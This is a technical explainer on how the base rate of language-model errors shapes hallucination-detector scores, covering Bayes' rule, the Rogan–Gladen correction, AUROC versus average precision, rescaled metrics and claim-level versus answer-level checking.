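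The choice between pplx and gpt-6-sol also depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Compared with pplx, gpt-6-sol catches an additional 25.6 percent of the wrong answers and raises false alarms on an additional 25.6 percent of the correct ones. The percentages match because the two judges have the same balanced accuracy. This makes gpt-6-sol the better choice exactly when πM exceeds (1 − π)C. At a base rate of 35 percent, a miss has to be more than about 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm. At 5 percent it has to be more than 19 times as bad, and at 1 percent more than 99 times.

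### How often language models are wrong

Designers set the base rate of errors in many benchmarks. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) list the base rates of four benchmarks that supply a source text with each question. The rate is 50 percent in HaluEval, because its designers had ChatGPT write plausible false answers to pair with the correct ones. It is 44.5 percent in Dolly, 35 percent in TRIVIA+, which Chen and colleagues built themselves, and 29.1 percent in the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

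Errors can be common even in conversations with real users. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) present AuthenHallu, a benchmark of 400 two-exchange conversations that people had with 25 models between April and August 2023. Annotators found errors in 251 of the 800 responses, or 31.4 percent, and the rate reached 60 percent on topics such as arithmetic and dates.

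That figure depends on what counts as an error and on which conversations qualify. In 85 of the 251 cases, the response conflicted with the user's request, for instance by describing a drug when the user had asked how to make it. In 157 cases, the response contradicted known facts, so a benchmark of factual errors alone would have a base rate of about 20 percent. Ren and colleagues also left out story writing, programming, and conversations of any other length. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so the rate for the same questions is probably much lower today.

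A lower error rate would make warnings from the detectors tested on these data less reliable. Qwen-3-32B, which had the highest F1 score, had a precision of 63.3 percent and a recall of 64.5 percent, which imply a false alarm rate of about 17 percent. A reviewer would read 1.6 flags for each error found. If newer models made errors in only 5 percent of responses and the detector's recall and false alarm rate stayed the same, the reviewer would read six flags for each error found.

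Newer models still make many errors on difficult questions. *HalluHard* (2026) starts conversations from 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and counts a claim as hallucinated if the cited source does not exist or does not support it. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60 percent of cases without web search and in just over 30 percent with it. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rates were 53.8 and 38.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

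The average combines kinds of error that have very different base rates. On the research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6 to 7 percent, but its rate of unsupported content fell only from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. With web search, the detector in the first table would have a precision of about 40 percent for faulty references and about 79 percent for unsupported content. The base rate can also change within a conversation. The Decoder reports that it rose from turn to turn in most subjects, partly because models repeated their earlier mistakes, but fell in programming, where later questions tended to be narrower.

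### What a published "hallucination rate" measures

OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, then 2 percent a few hours later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, measured a rate of 51 percent for the same model. A gap that wide suggests different questions, different definitions or both. A reader needs to know the numerator and denominator of either rate before using it in Bayes' rule.

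The definition behind the 51 percent is public. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of 6,000 factual questions without tools, in which the instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. A grading model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The hallucination rate is

H = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

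The denominator leaves out every correct answer. H therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer on the questions it fails to get right, when it could have admitted that it did not know. A detector that checks the model's answers has a different base rate, the share of wrong answers among the answers given. If a is accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, then wrong answers make up H(1 − a) of all questions. Leaving aside partially correct answers, the base rate is

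π = H(1 − a) / (a + H(1 − a))

The next table applies this to two models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025 and two from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026. For the newer models, the page gives a net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), and the missing values can be calculated from it.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers among all questions | Wrong answers among answers given |
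|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 69% (derived) | 22% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% (derived) | 11% | 5% | 7% |

More than half of the answers from each of the two older models were wrong, although their hallucination rates were 26 and 81 percent. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined far more often, but it also answered far fewer questions correctly. About three quarters of Claude Fable 5.1's answers are right, even though its hallucination rate is 69 percent. The detector in the first table would have a precision of about 74 percent on Claude Fable 5.1's answers and 41 percent on Gemini 4 Carbon's, because a flag is less likely to be correct when fewer of the generator's answers are wrong.

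These base rates don't describe everyday use, because the questions are meant to be hard. Jackson and colleagues tested their questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. The 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis notes that most models' scores fell as a result, although the models had not changed.

### How benchmarks enrich errors

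Benchmark designers have a good reason to raise the share of errors. If 1 percent of answers are wrong, people have to label about 20,000 answers to find 200 errors. If 35 percent are wrong, they have to label fewer than 600.

TRIVIA+ has a 35 percent error rate because its questions were filtered. Chen and colleagues took questions from five existing datasets and had the largest of their three generators answer them. They compared each answer with the reference answer using ROUGE, a measure of shared wording, and kept only the questions whose answers scored below 0.1, because they expected such answers to be wrong more often. The other two generators then answered the same questions, and people labeled the answers from all three. The models made these errors on their own, unlike the errors in HaluEval.

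The filter also affects which correct answers the benchmark contains. A correct answer can share little wording with the reference, for example when it explains at length what the reference states in one word. The correct answers in such a benchmark are therefore likely to be unusual, and the false alarm rate measured on them may not hold for ordinary correct answers.

*HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on simulated worlds whose true state is known. Its "hard subset" consists of 12 combinations of level and text format, chosen because at least five models had hallucination rates of 20 percent or more on them. OpenAI's o3 has the lowest average rate on this subset, at 15.5 percent. The models can be expected to err less often on the levels left out.

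A designer can enrich a benchmark by filtering for likely errors and still estimate the natural base rate by labeling a random sample of the discarded answers. Suppose the filter keeps 10 percent of the answers and 35 percent of those are wrong, while 3 percent of a sample from the discarded 90 percent are wrong. The natural base rate is then 0.10 × 0.35 + 0.90 × 0.03, or about 6 percent. Without that sample, an operator can't determine from the enriched benchmark how often errors occur.

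### Estimating the error rate from the flags

An operator who knows a detector's recall and false alarm rate can run the calculation backwards and estimate how many answers are wrong. The share of answers flagged, f, combines true and false flags:

f = πR + (1 − π)F = F + π(R − F)

Solving for π gives

π = (f − F) / (R − F)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If a detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1 flags 17 percent of a large collection of answers, the estimated share of wrong answers is (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, or 10 percent. Of the 17 percentage points flagged, 8 come from real errors and 9 from false alarms. The denominator, R − F, is Peirce's score from the previous section, now usually called Youden's J.

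The uncorrected share of flagged answers overestimates the error rate when errors are rare and underestimates it when they are common. For this detector, false alarms and missed errors cancel at a base rate of one third. The correction can also give an impossible error rate. If the detector flagged only 8 percent of the answers, the corrected estimate would be about −3 percent, a sign that the sample is small or that the false alarm rate does not apply to it.

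Researchers often report what a language model judge says about another model as if it were the other model's true score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose the Rogan–Gladen correction instead, with a confidence interval. They estimate accuracy, the share of correct answers, but the calculation is the same once correct and wrong change places. People label a calibration set, from which Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's two rates. With n answers in the collection and a calibration set of m₁ wrong and m₀ correct answers, the variance of the estimate is roughly

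[f(1 − f) / n + π²R(1 − R) / m₁ + (1 − π)²F(1 − F) / m₀] / (R − F)²

If n is 10,000 and the calibration set contains 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, the 95 percent interval around the example's estimate of 10 percent is about ±7.7 percentage points. Nearly all of this comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate F, because F applies to the 90 percent of answers that are correct. Judging more answers would barely narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels between the two groups. Here it gives about 45 wrong and 155 correct answers, which narrows the interval to ±6.4 points. Their full method also adjusts the estimates for small samples.

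In the paper's simulations, with a judge that caught 70 percent of errors and had a 10 percent false alarm rate, the corrected intervals contained the true value close to 95 percent of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few values. The paper also tests the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two responses, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models, but the intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide.

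Human labels alone can give a more precise estimate of the base rate than the corrected judge. If people label 200 answers drawn at random from the collection in the example, the share that are wrong estimates the base rate with an interval of about ±4.2 points. Using the same 200 labels to correct the judge gives about ±6.3. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge does better. By their formula, a judge whose recall and specificity are equal needs both to be at least 85 percent when half the answers are wrong, and about 93 percent when one in ten is. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

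Labels from the collection itself are more useful when combined with the detector's flags. PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts with the share of labeled answers that are wrong. It then adjusts that estimate according to whether the detector flags a larger or smaller share of the whole collection than of the labeled sample. The adjustment is smaller when the detector is weaker. With the numbers above, the interval shrinks to about ±3.5 points.

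### When the detector's rates come from other data

One advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction over these alternatives is that its labels can come from elsewhere. An operator could take recall and the false alarm rate from a published benchmark without labeling anything themselves. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the benchmark has a different base rate, provided recall and the false alarm rate are the same in both settings.

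Other corrections can give wrong estimates when the error rate changes. Suppose the detector in the example was tested on a benchmark where half the answers are wrong, and 89 percent of the flagged answers and 18 percent of the unflagged ones were wrong. In the new collection, 17 percent of answers are flagged. An operator who applied the benchmark percentages to it would estimate that 30 percent of the answers are wrong. Another method takes the difference between the benchmark's shares of wrong and flagged answers, 50 minus 45 percent, and adds it to the new share of flags, which gives 22 percent. Only the Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the true figure of 10 percent.

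That condition is hard to meet. Suppose the false alarm rate on the new collection is 0.15, but the operator still uses 0.10. The detector flags 21.5 percent of the answers, and the estimated base rate is 16 percent instead of the true 10. With a weaker detector, whose recall is 0.4, the same mistake gives an estimate of 25 percent. The error in the estimate is (1 − π) times the error in F, divided by the R − F that the operator assumed, so it grows as R − F shrinks. Changing only the model that generates the answers can shift the rates this much. For pplx on RAGTruth, R − F was about 0.70 on Llama-2's responses but only 0.08 on those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

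Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how this affects a comparison between two models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers, and two other models judged them. On biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma 3's answers: their R − F was 0.09 and 0.18, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's.

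| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead in biology, in points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one set of rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With shared rates, the corrected result was worse than the uncorrected one, and its 95 percent intervals lay entirely below zero. Separate rates removed the false confidence, but the intervals then ran from about −64 to at least +35 points. PPI++ gave the right winner but overestimated the lead. On mathematics, the two models were practically level, and the judges' rates differed less from one model to the other. The correction with shared rates still gave Qwen a clear lead, of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, while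 PPI++ came within about a point of the true difference.

Fiedler therefore recommends measuring R − F separately for each generator before correcting anything, and weakening the conclusion if R − F is low or differs between generators. This requires labels for every generator, so borrowing rates saves much less labelling work.

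## Which scores can be compared between benchmarks with different base rates?

Suppose researchers test one detector on three benchmarks, and on each it flags 80 percent of the wrong answers and 10 percent of the correct ones. The benchmarks differ only in their base rates. Half the answers are wrong on the first, 29 percent on the second (about the rate in the question-answering part of RAGTruth) and 5 percent on the third. The detector works equally well on all three, but many of its scores change:

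| Score | 50% wrong | 29% wrong | 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| MCC | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
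| Average precision | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.59 |

The table's AUROC and average precision values are calculated on the assumption that the scores of wrong answers and of correct answers follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation and with means 2.12 standard deviations apart.

The detector seems to do badly on the third benchmark when judged by F1, but best there when judged by accuracy.

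### Why some scores change

Recall depends only on the wrong answers, and the false alarm rate depends only on the correct ones. Discarding half the wrong answers at random would therefore leave both about the same. It would also barely change any score calculated from these two alone, such as balanced accuracy or the ratio R / F, by which a flag multiplies the odds of an error. AUROC would stay about the same too, because it compares one wrong answer with one correct answer at a time.

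Precision changes with the base rate, as Bayes' rule shows, and F1 and average precision change with it. Accuracy changes for another reason. It is an average of recall and specificity, weighted by the base rate:

accuracy = πR + (1 − π)(1 − F)

Accuracy therefore rises with the base rate if recall is higher than specificity, falls if recall is lower, and stays constant if the two are equal (*Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*). Here specificity is 0.90 and recall is 0.80, so accuracy falls as errors become more common.

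Kappa and MCC have a chance value of zero at every base rate, but the scores of a detector that performs better than chance still change with the base rate. This detector's kappa falls from 0.70 to 0.39.

### The dispute over AUROC and average precision

Many researchers hold that AUROC looks too favorable when the class of interest is rare, and that average precision is then the better score. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues for this view with simulated classifiers. At one threshold, one classifier finds 500 of 1,000 positive items and wrongly flags 16 percent of the negative ones. Increasing the number of negative items from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the number of false alarms from 160 to 1,600 and lowers the share of flags that are correct from about three quarters to about one quarter, while the AUROC stays at 0.8.

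A second simulated classifier also has an AUROC of 0.8 but puts more positive items at the very top of its list. The score distributions that Saito and Rehmsmeier used show how much the two differ:

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average precision with 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Recall at a false alarm rate of 1% | 4% | 32% |
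| False alarm rate at a recall of 95% | 53% | 81% |

A reviewer who can read only a few flags would be much better off with the second classifier. Average precision reflects this advantage, while AUROC does not. But the last row shows that someone who must catch nearly every error would raise fewer false alarms with the first classifier.

Saito and Rehmsmeier also compared programs that search for one type of gene, using a dataset with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but its area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a higher area under the precision-recall curve, 0.106.

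McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the view that rarity alone makes average precision the better score. They found 424 papers that assert it, 167 of them without a citation. Their argument starts from two formulas. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen error, F(t) the share of correct items that score above t, and q(t) the share of all items that do. Then

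AUROC = 1 − E[F(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[F(t) / q(t)]

where E stands for the average over all errors. Both formulas subtract a penalty for correct items that rank above errors. AUROC gives every such case the same weight. AUPRC divides by q(t), which is small near the top of the list, so a false alarm there costs more.

A second theorem concerns the smallest possible improvement to a ranking, which is to swap a correct item with an error directly below it. Take eight answers in the order correct, wrong, wrong, correct, wrong, correct, correct, correct. Two such swaps are possible:

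| Ranking | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| First and second answers swapped | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Fourth and fifth answers swapped | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Either swap raises AUROC by 1/15, because it corrects the order of one of the 3 × 5 = 15 pairs of a wrong and a correct answer. The swap at the top of the ranking raises average precision more than three times as much as the other swap does.

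The theorem states that the higher swap always adds more to AUPRC. This tends to hold for average precision calculated item by item, but there are exceptions. Swapping a correct answer in position i with the error just below it adds k / (P × i × (i + 1)), where P is the number of errors on the list and k is the number of errors down to and including the one being swapped. In a list that starts with four correct answers, then three wrong, one correct and one wrong, the lower swap adds slightly more than the higher one.

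McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between average precision and AUROC should depend on how the detector will be used, not on how rare errors are. They recommend average precision when false alarms are a serious problem and only the top of the list will receive attention. They recommend AUROC when misses are a serious problem, and when nobody yet knows how people will use the detector. They answer the complaint that AUROC values look misleadingly high by saying that, when comparing models, it matters only whether the score rises with the right improvements, not how high it is. This answers the complaint for someone choosing between detectors, but not for a reader who takes an AUROC of 0.93 to mean that most flags will be right.

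They also show that average precision can favor improvements in groups where positives are common. In a simulation with two groups, with base rates of 5 and 1 percent, they repeatedly made whichever random change to the ranking most improved overall average precision. The ranking improved within the first group and got worse within the second. Similarly, if a developer tunes a detector for average precision on a benchmark that mixes error-prone arithmetic with easy factual questions, its ranking could improve within the arithmetic questions and get worse within the factual ones.

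Beam (2023), in *Resolving power*, used simulations to compare how well AUROC and average precision distinguish classifiers of similar quality despite chance variation in a limited sample. AUROC was usually better, but average precision was better at distinguishing good classifiers of rare outcomes.

All these arguments are about choosing between detectors on the same data. Whichever side is right, average precision cannot be compared between benchmarks with different base rates.

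### Finding the first word of a hallucination

Base rates are especially low when a detector has to find the exact point where a hallucination begins. In *External Observers May See More Clearly*, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) trained detectors on the internal activations of small language models to label each token as the start of a hallucinated passage, the continuation of one, or neither. In the test answers by SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), 2.4 percent of the tokens were starts and 26.6 percent were continuations. The table compares a simple probe with BERT-CRF, a detector that also uses the surrounding tokens.

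| Target | Detector | AUROC | Average precision | Chance value of average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a passage | Probe | 0.900 | 0.330 | 0.024 |
| Start of a passage | BERT-CRF | 0.895 | 0.362 | 0.024 |
| Continuation | Probe | 0.716 | 0.460 | 0.266 |
| Continuation | BERT-CRF | 0.735 | 0.446 | 0.266 |

Both detectors are much better at finding starts than continuations by AUROC, though they seem better at finding continuations by average precision. AUROC gives the fairer comparison because continuations are eleven times as common as starts, and even random scores would get an average precision of 0.266 on continuations.

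Gupta and Buscaldi note that AUROC can be "overly optimistic under imbalance" and use average precision as their main score. They describe BERT-CRF's average precision of 0.362 on starts in SmolLM2's answers as a 15-fold improvement over chance. Multiples of chance are no more comparable between benchmarks than the raw values. In answers by a larger model, Mistral 7B, only 0.48 percent of tokens were starts, and the best detector using Mistral's own activations had an average precision of 0.221, about 46 times chance. That doesn't make it three times as good as BERT-CRF, because a perfect detector would reach 209 times chance on Mistral's answers and only 41 times on SmolLM2's.

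The two scores can also rank detectors differently, even on the same tokens. On starts, BERT-CRF has the higher average precision, while the probe has a very slightly higher AUROC. The conflict between the scores was larger when Gupta and Buscaldi gave the probe randomly chosen model layers instead of the ones they had selected. Its average precision rose from 0.330 to 0.380, while its AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.854. All these results come from a single training run per detector, so some of the differences may be luck.

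The study's main finding is that activations from a second model that reads the text can be at least as useful for detection as those from the model that wrote it. This finding doesn't depend on comparing scores across base rates, because the detectors were tested on the same answers. On SmolLM2's answers, activations from Gemma 2 gave an average precision of 0.471 for starts. On Mistral's answers, the best result with activations from the smaller SmolLM2 was 0.242, compared with 0.221 with Mistral's own. The Mistral test contained only 57 starts, however, and two of the five detector designs did better with Mistral's activations.

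### Precision at an agreed base rate

Precision can be made comparable by calculating what it would have been at one agreed base rate. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, do this by reweighting the false positives. If π is the benchmark's base rate and π₀ the agreed one, then

precision at π₀ = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

The first of the three benchmarks has 1,000 answers, half of them wrong, and the detector produces 400 true positives and 50 false positives on it. For a reference rate of 5 percent, the weight w on false positives is 19, so precision is 400 / (400 + 19 × 50), or 0.30. On the second benchmark, the detector produces 232 true positives and 71 false positives, and w is 7.76, so precision is also 0.30. Both values match the precision measured on the third benchmark.

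The same method works for F1, which at the reference rate is

F1 at π₀ = 2R / (1 + R + F × (1 − π₀) / π₀)

At a base rate of 5 percent, this gives an F1 of 0.43 for all three benchmarks. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on controlling language models through their internal features, uses this version of F1. Average precision can also be corrected by recalculating the precision at each point of the ranking for the chosen base rate.

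An older way to get the same result is to discard errors or correct items at random until the benchmark has the desired base rate. A single random selection may keep the easy items, so researchers have to average over many. On a set of credit card payments with 0.17 percent fraud, Siblini and colleagues found that their formula closely matched the average of 1,000 such selections.

The choice of π₀ affects which detector scores highest, because it determines how heavily false alarms count. Siblini and colleagues ranked 30 models with various scores on four datasets with base rates below 1 percent. With π₀ at 50 percent, the rankings from the corrected scores were closer to AUROC's than to those from the same scores uncorrected. They therefore advise choosing a realistic rate, such as the average over the groups being compared. Before deployment, an operator can set π₀ to the lowest base rate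 they expect to get a worst-case score.

The formula gives imprecise results when there is little data. Suppose a benchmark contains 500 correct answers and a detector with a recall of 0.8 wrongly flags five of them. Its false alarm rate is 1 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.3 to 2.3 percent. At a reference base rate of 1 percent, its precision would be 45 percent, with an interval from about 26 to 71 percent.

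### Other ways to put scores on a common scale

**Recall at a fixed false alarm rate** does not depend on the base rate. The researcher sets the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 1 percent of the correct answers, and then reports recall. Unlike AUROC, this score shows how the detector performs at a threshold that someone might really use. It distinguishes the two simulated classifiers above, which have recalls of 4 and 32 percent. The detector in the three-benchmark example would have a recall of 42 percent at this setting, under the same assumption of normal curves. However, the threshold depends on very few items. With 200 correct answers, the two highest-scoring ones determine it.

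**Precision-recall-gain curves.** Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, rescale both precision and recall so that the base rate becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

recall gain = (R − π) / ((1 − π) × R)

The first formula simplifies to 1 − F / R, so precision gain doesn't depend on the base rate. It is 0.875 for the example detector on all three benchmarks. Recall gain rises from 0.75 to 0.90 to 0.99 as errors become rarer, so the area under the gain curve still changes with the base rate. Siblini and colleagues add that when positives are very rare, nearly all gains are close to 1, which makes the curve hard to use. They suggest using the reference rate in these formulas as well. Flach and Kull show that the area under an ordinary precision-recall curve can be higher for a model with a lower expected F1, whereas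 the area under the gain curve corresponds to expected F1 on a rescaled axis.

**The prediction rejection ratio.** An operator withholds answers one at a time, starting with the most suspicious, and plots how many errors remain. The faster the curve falls, the better the ranking. If A is the area under this curve, the ratio is

PRR = (A for random order − A) / (A for random order − A for perfect order)

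The ratio is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. In the six-answer list from the first section, three errors remain at the start, then 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 as each answer is removed. The area is 6.5, compared with 9 for a random order and 4.5 for a perfect one, so the ratio is (9 − 6.5) / (9 − 4.5), or 0.56.

With yes-or-no labels, this version of the ratio always equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so it doesn't depend on the base rate either, but it adds no information beyond AUROC. It is more useful when the labels are grades, such as the share of claims in an answer that are correct, because AUROC can't use those directly. Some researchers instead plot the average quality of the answers that remain. The ratio calculated from that plot changes with the base rate, even though it is also 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

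### When the errors themselves change

All these methods assume that the detector's scores for errors keep the same distribution when the base rate changes, and that its scores for correct answers do too. This assumption holds if errors are removed from a benchmark at random. It often fails when the base rate falls because the generator has improved, since the improvement may remove the obvious errors first.

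Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of obvious errors and 40 percent of subtle ones, and flags 10 percent of correct answers. It checks 1,000 answers from each of two generators:

| | Older generator | Better generator |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 240, of which 216 flagged | 10, of which 9 flagged |
| Subtle errors | 60, of which 24 flagged | 40, of which 16 flagged |
| Correct answers | 700, of which 70 flagged | 950, of which 95 flagged |
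| Base rate | 30% | 5% |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Precision | 77% | 21% |

The detector detects each kind of error as well as before. But an operator who used the older generator's results to recalculate precision at a 5 percent base rate would expect 30 percent of flags to be right, when only 21 percent would be.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a much larger effect in real models. They had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B recognized 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a weak generator, but only 17 percent of those by Qwen3-32B, a strong one. If the false alarm rate and the base rate of errors were both 5 percent for each generator, Qwen2.5-72B's precision would be 42 percent on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions and 15 percent on Qwen3-32B's.

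The problems are unlikely to explain this difference, because Zhou and colleagues calculated these rates only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once. They attribute it to the kind of mistake. Weak generators more often contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and reasoned consistently from it. The same pattern appeared in general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and with nearly all the judges.

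The false alarm rate can also change. In the same study, judges rejected more correct solutions when the problems were harder. Many judges compared the solution with one of their own, which was often wrong on hard problems. A harder benchmark can therefore have both a higher base rate and a higher false alarm rate.

Detectors that measure agreement between samples have a similar problem. Darshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, asked four small models each question three times and divided the wrong answers into those the model mostly repeated and those that varied. Between 16 and 77 percent of errors were of the repeated kind, depending on the model and the dataset. Two of the models, LLaDA and Dream, had almost the same base rate on trivia questions:

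| | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| Share of errors that the model repeated | 77% | 30% |
| AUROC, repeated errors against correct answers | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| AUROC, varying errors against correct answers | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| AUROC, all errors (calculated from the rows above) | 0.61 | 0.77 |

The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for repeated and varying errors, weighted by each kind's share of the errors. With Dream's mix of errors, LLaDA's AUROC would have been about 0.83. The mix therefore more than accounts for the difference between the models, and no correction for the base rate would have revealed this. Part of the contrast between repeated and varying errors follows from how they are defined, since the detector measures the same agreement that Darshan and colleagues used to sort the errors. When they used other measures of how much the responses differed,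 the gap in AUROC between the two kinds shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29 but remained in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

A medical test can perform differently in groups with different mixes of mild and severe cases, which researchers call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which showed a link between a disease's prevalence and the test's sensitivity or specificity. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence. At that rate, a 30-point increase in prevalence would add 3 to 15 percentage points to the false alarm rate.

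A detector doesn't always perform worse on answers from a new generator. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a detector trained only on mathematical answers by GPT-4o-mini also worked well on answers by other models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B. But none of these models is a far stronger generator than GPT-4o-mini, so the test provides little evidence of how well the detector would find the subtler errors of a much better model.

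## Does it matter whether whole answers, claims or words are checked?

The base rate also depends on what counts as one item. Suppose 2 percent of a model's claims are wrong, every answer contains 30 claims, and the errors are independent. The probability that an answer has no errors is then 0.98³⁰, or 55 percent, so 45 percent of answers contain at least one. False alarms add up in the same way. If a claim checker wrongly flags 3 percent of correct claims, the probability that it flags nothing in a fully correct answer is 0.97³⁰, or 40 percent. If one flagged claim is enough to flag the answer, the checker flags 60 percent of fully correct answers.

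The table gives the results for this checker if it also catches 80 percent of wrong claims.

| | Scored on claims | Scored on 30-claim answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 45% |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| False alarm rate | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Precision | 35% | 57% |
| F1 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| F1 for flagging everything | 0.04 | 0.62 |

The checker has higher precision and F1 on whole answers than on individual claims, but its balanced accuracy is much higher on claims. Part of its recall on answers is luck, because in 9 percent of the answers that contain errors, it flags only claims that are correct.

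Longer correct answers are more likely to be wrongly flagged. The same checker flags 14 percent of correct answers with five claims and 95 percent of those with 100. To keep the false alarm rate on 30-claim answers at 5 percent, it could wrongly flag only about 0.17 percent of correct claims.

### When errors come together

Errors within an answer are often not independent. A model that has little information about a subject tends to get several details wrong, and a later claim may repeat an earlier mistake. If 2 percent of claims are wrong, the share of 30-claim answers with an error can be anywhere from 2 to 60 percent. It is 2 percent if every claim in a faulty answer is wrong, and 60 percent if no answer has more than one error.

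Suppose one answer in ten deals with an unfamiliar subject and has a fifth of its claims wrong, while the other answers have no errors. The base rate of errors is still 2 percent for claims, but for answers it falls from 45 percent to 10. The next table compares two rules for turning flagged claims into a verdict on the answer.

| | Independent errors, one flag needed | Independent errors, three flags needed | Clustered errors, one flag needed | Clustered errors, three flags needed |
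|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94% | 27% | almost 100% | 93% |
| False alarm rate | 60% | 6% | 60% | 6% |
| Precision | 57% | 79% | 16% | 63% |

Requiring three flags to call an answer faulty works well when errors cluster, because a faulty answer then contains about six wrong claims. If errors are independent, faulty answers usually contain only one wrong claim, so the rule misses most of them.

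False alarms can cluster too. A checker that retrieves the wrong document may reject every claim in a correct answer. Fewer than 60 percent of correct answers would then have a flag, but requiring three flags would remove fewer of the false alarms. The rates for claims do not determine the rates for whole answers, so an operator who wants to act on whole answers has to measure recall and the false alarm rate on whole answers.

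### Splitting an answer into claims

Someone also has to decide what the claims are. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, use the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, so the sentence contains two mistakes. Three ways of splitting it give three different error rates:

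| Claims about Babbage | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| He was a mathematician | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| He was a French mathematician; he was a philosopher and food critic | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| He was a mathematician; he was a philosopher; he was a food critic; he was French | 2 of 4 | 50% |

The first split leaves out both mistakes, so no checker could find them. The second attaches each mistake to something true. A splitter can also add claims that are not in the sentence, such as that Babbage was a dancer, and these are then counted as the generator's errors.

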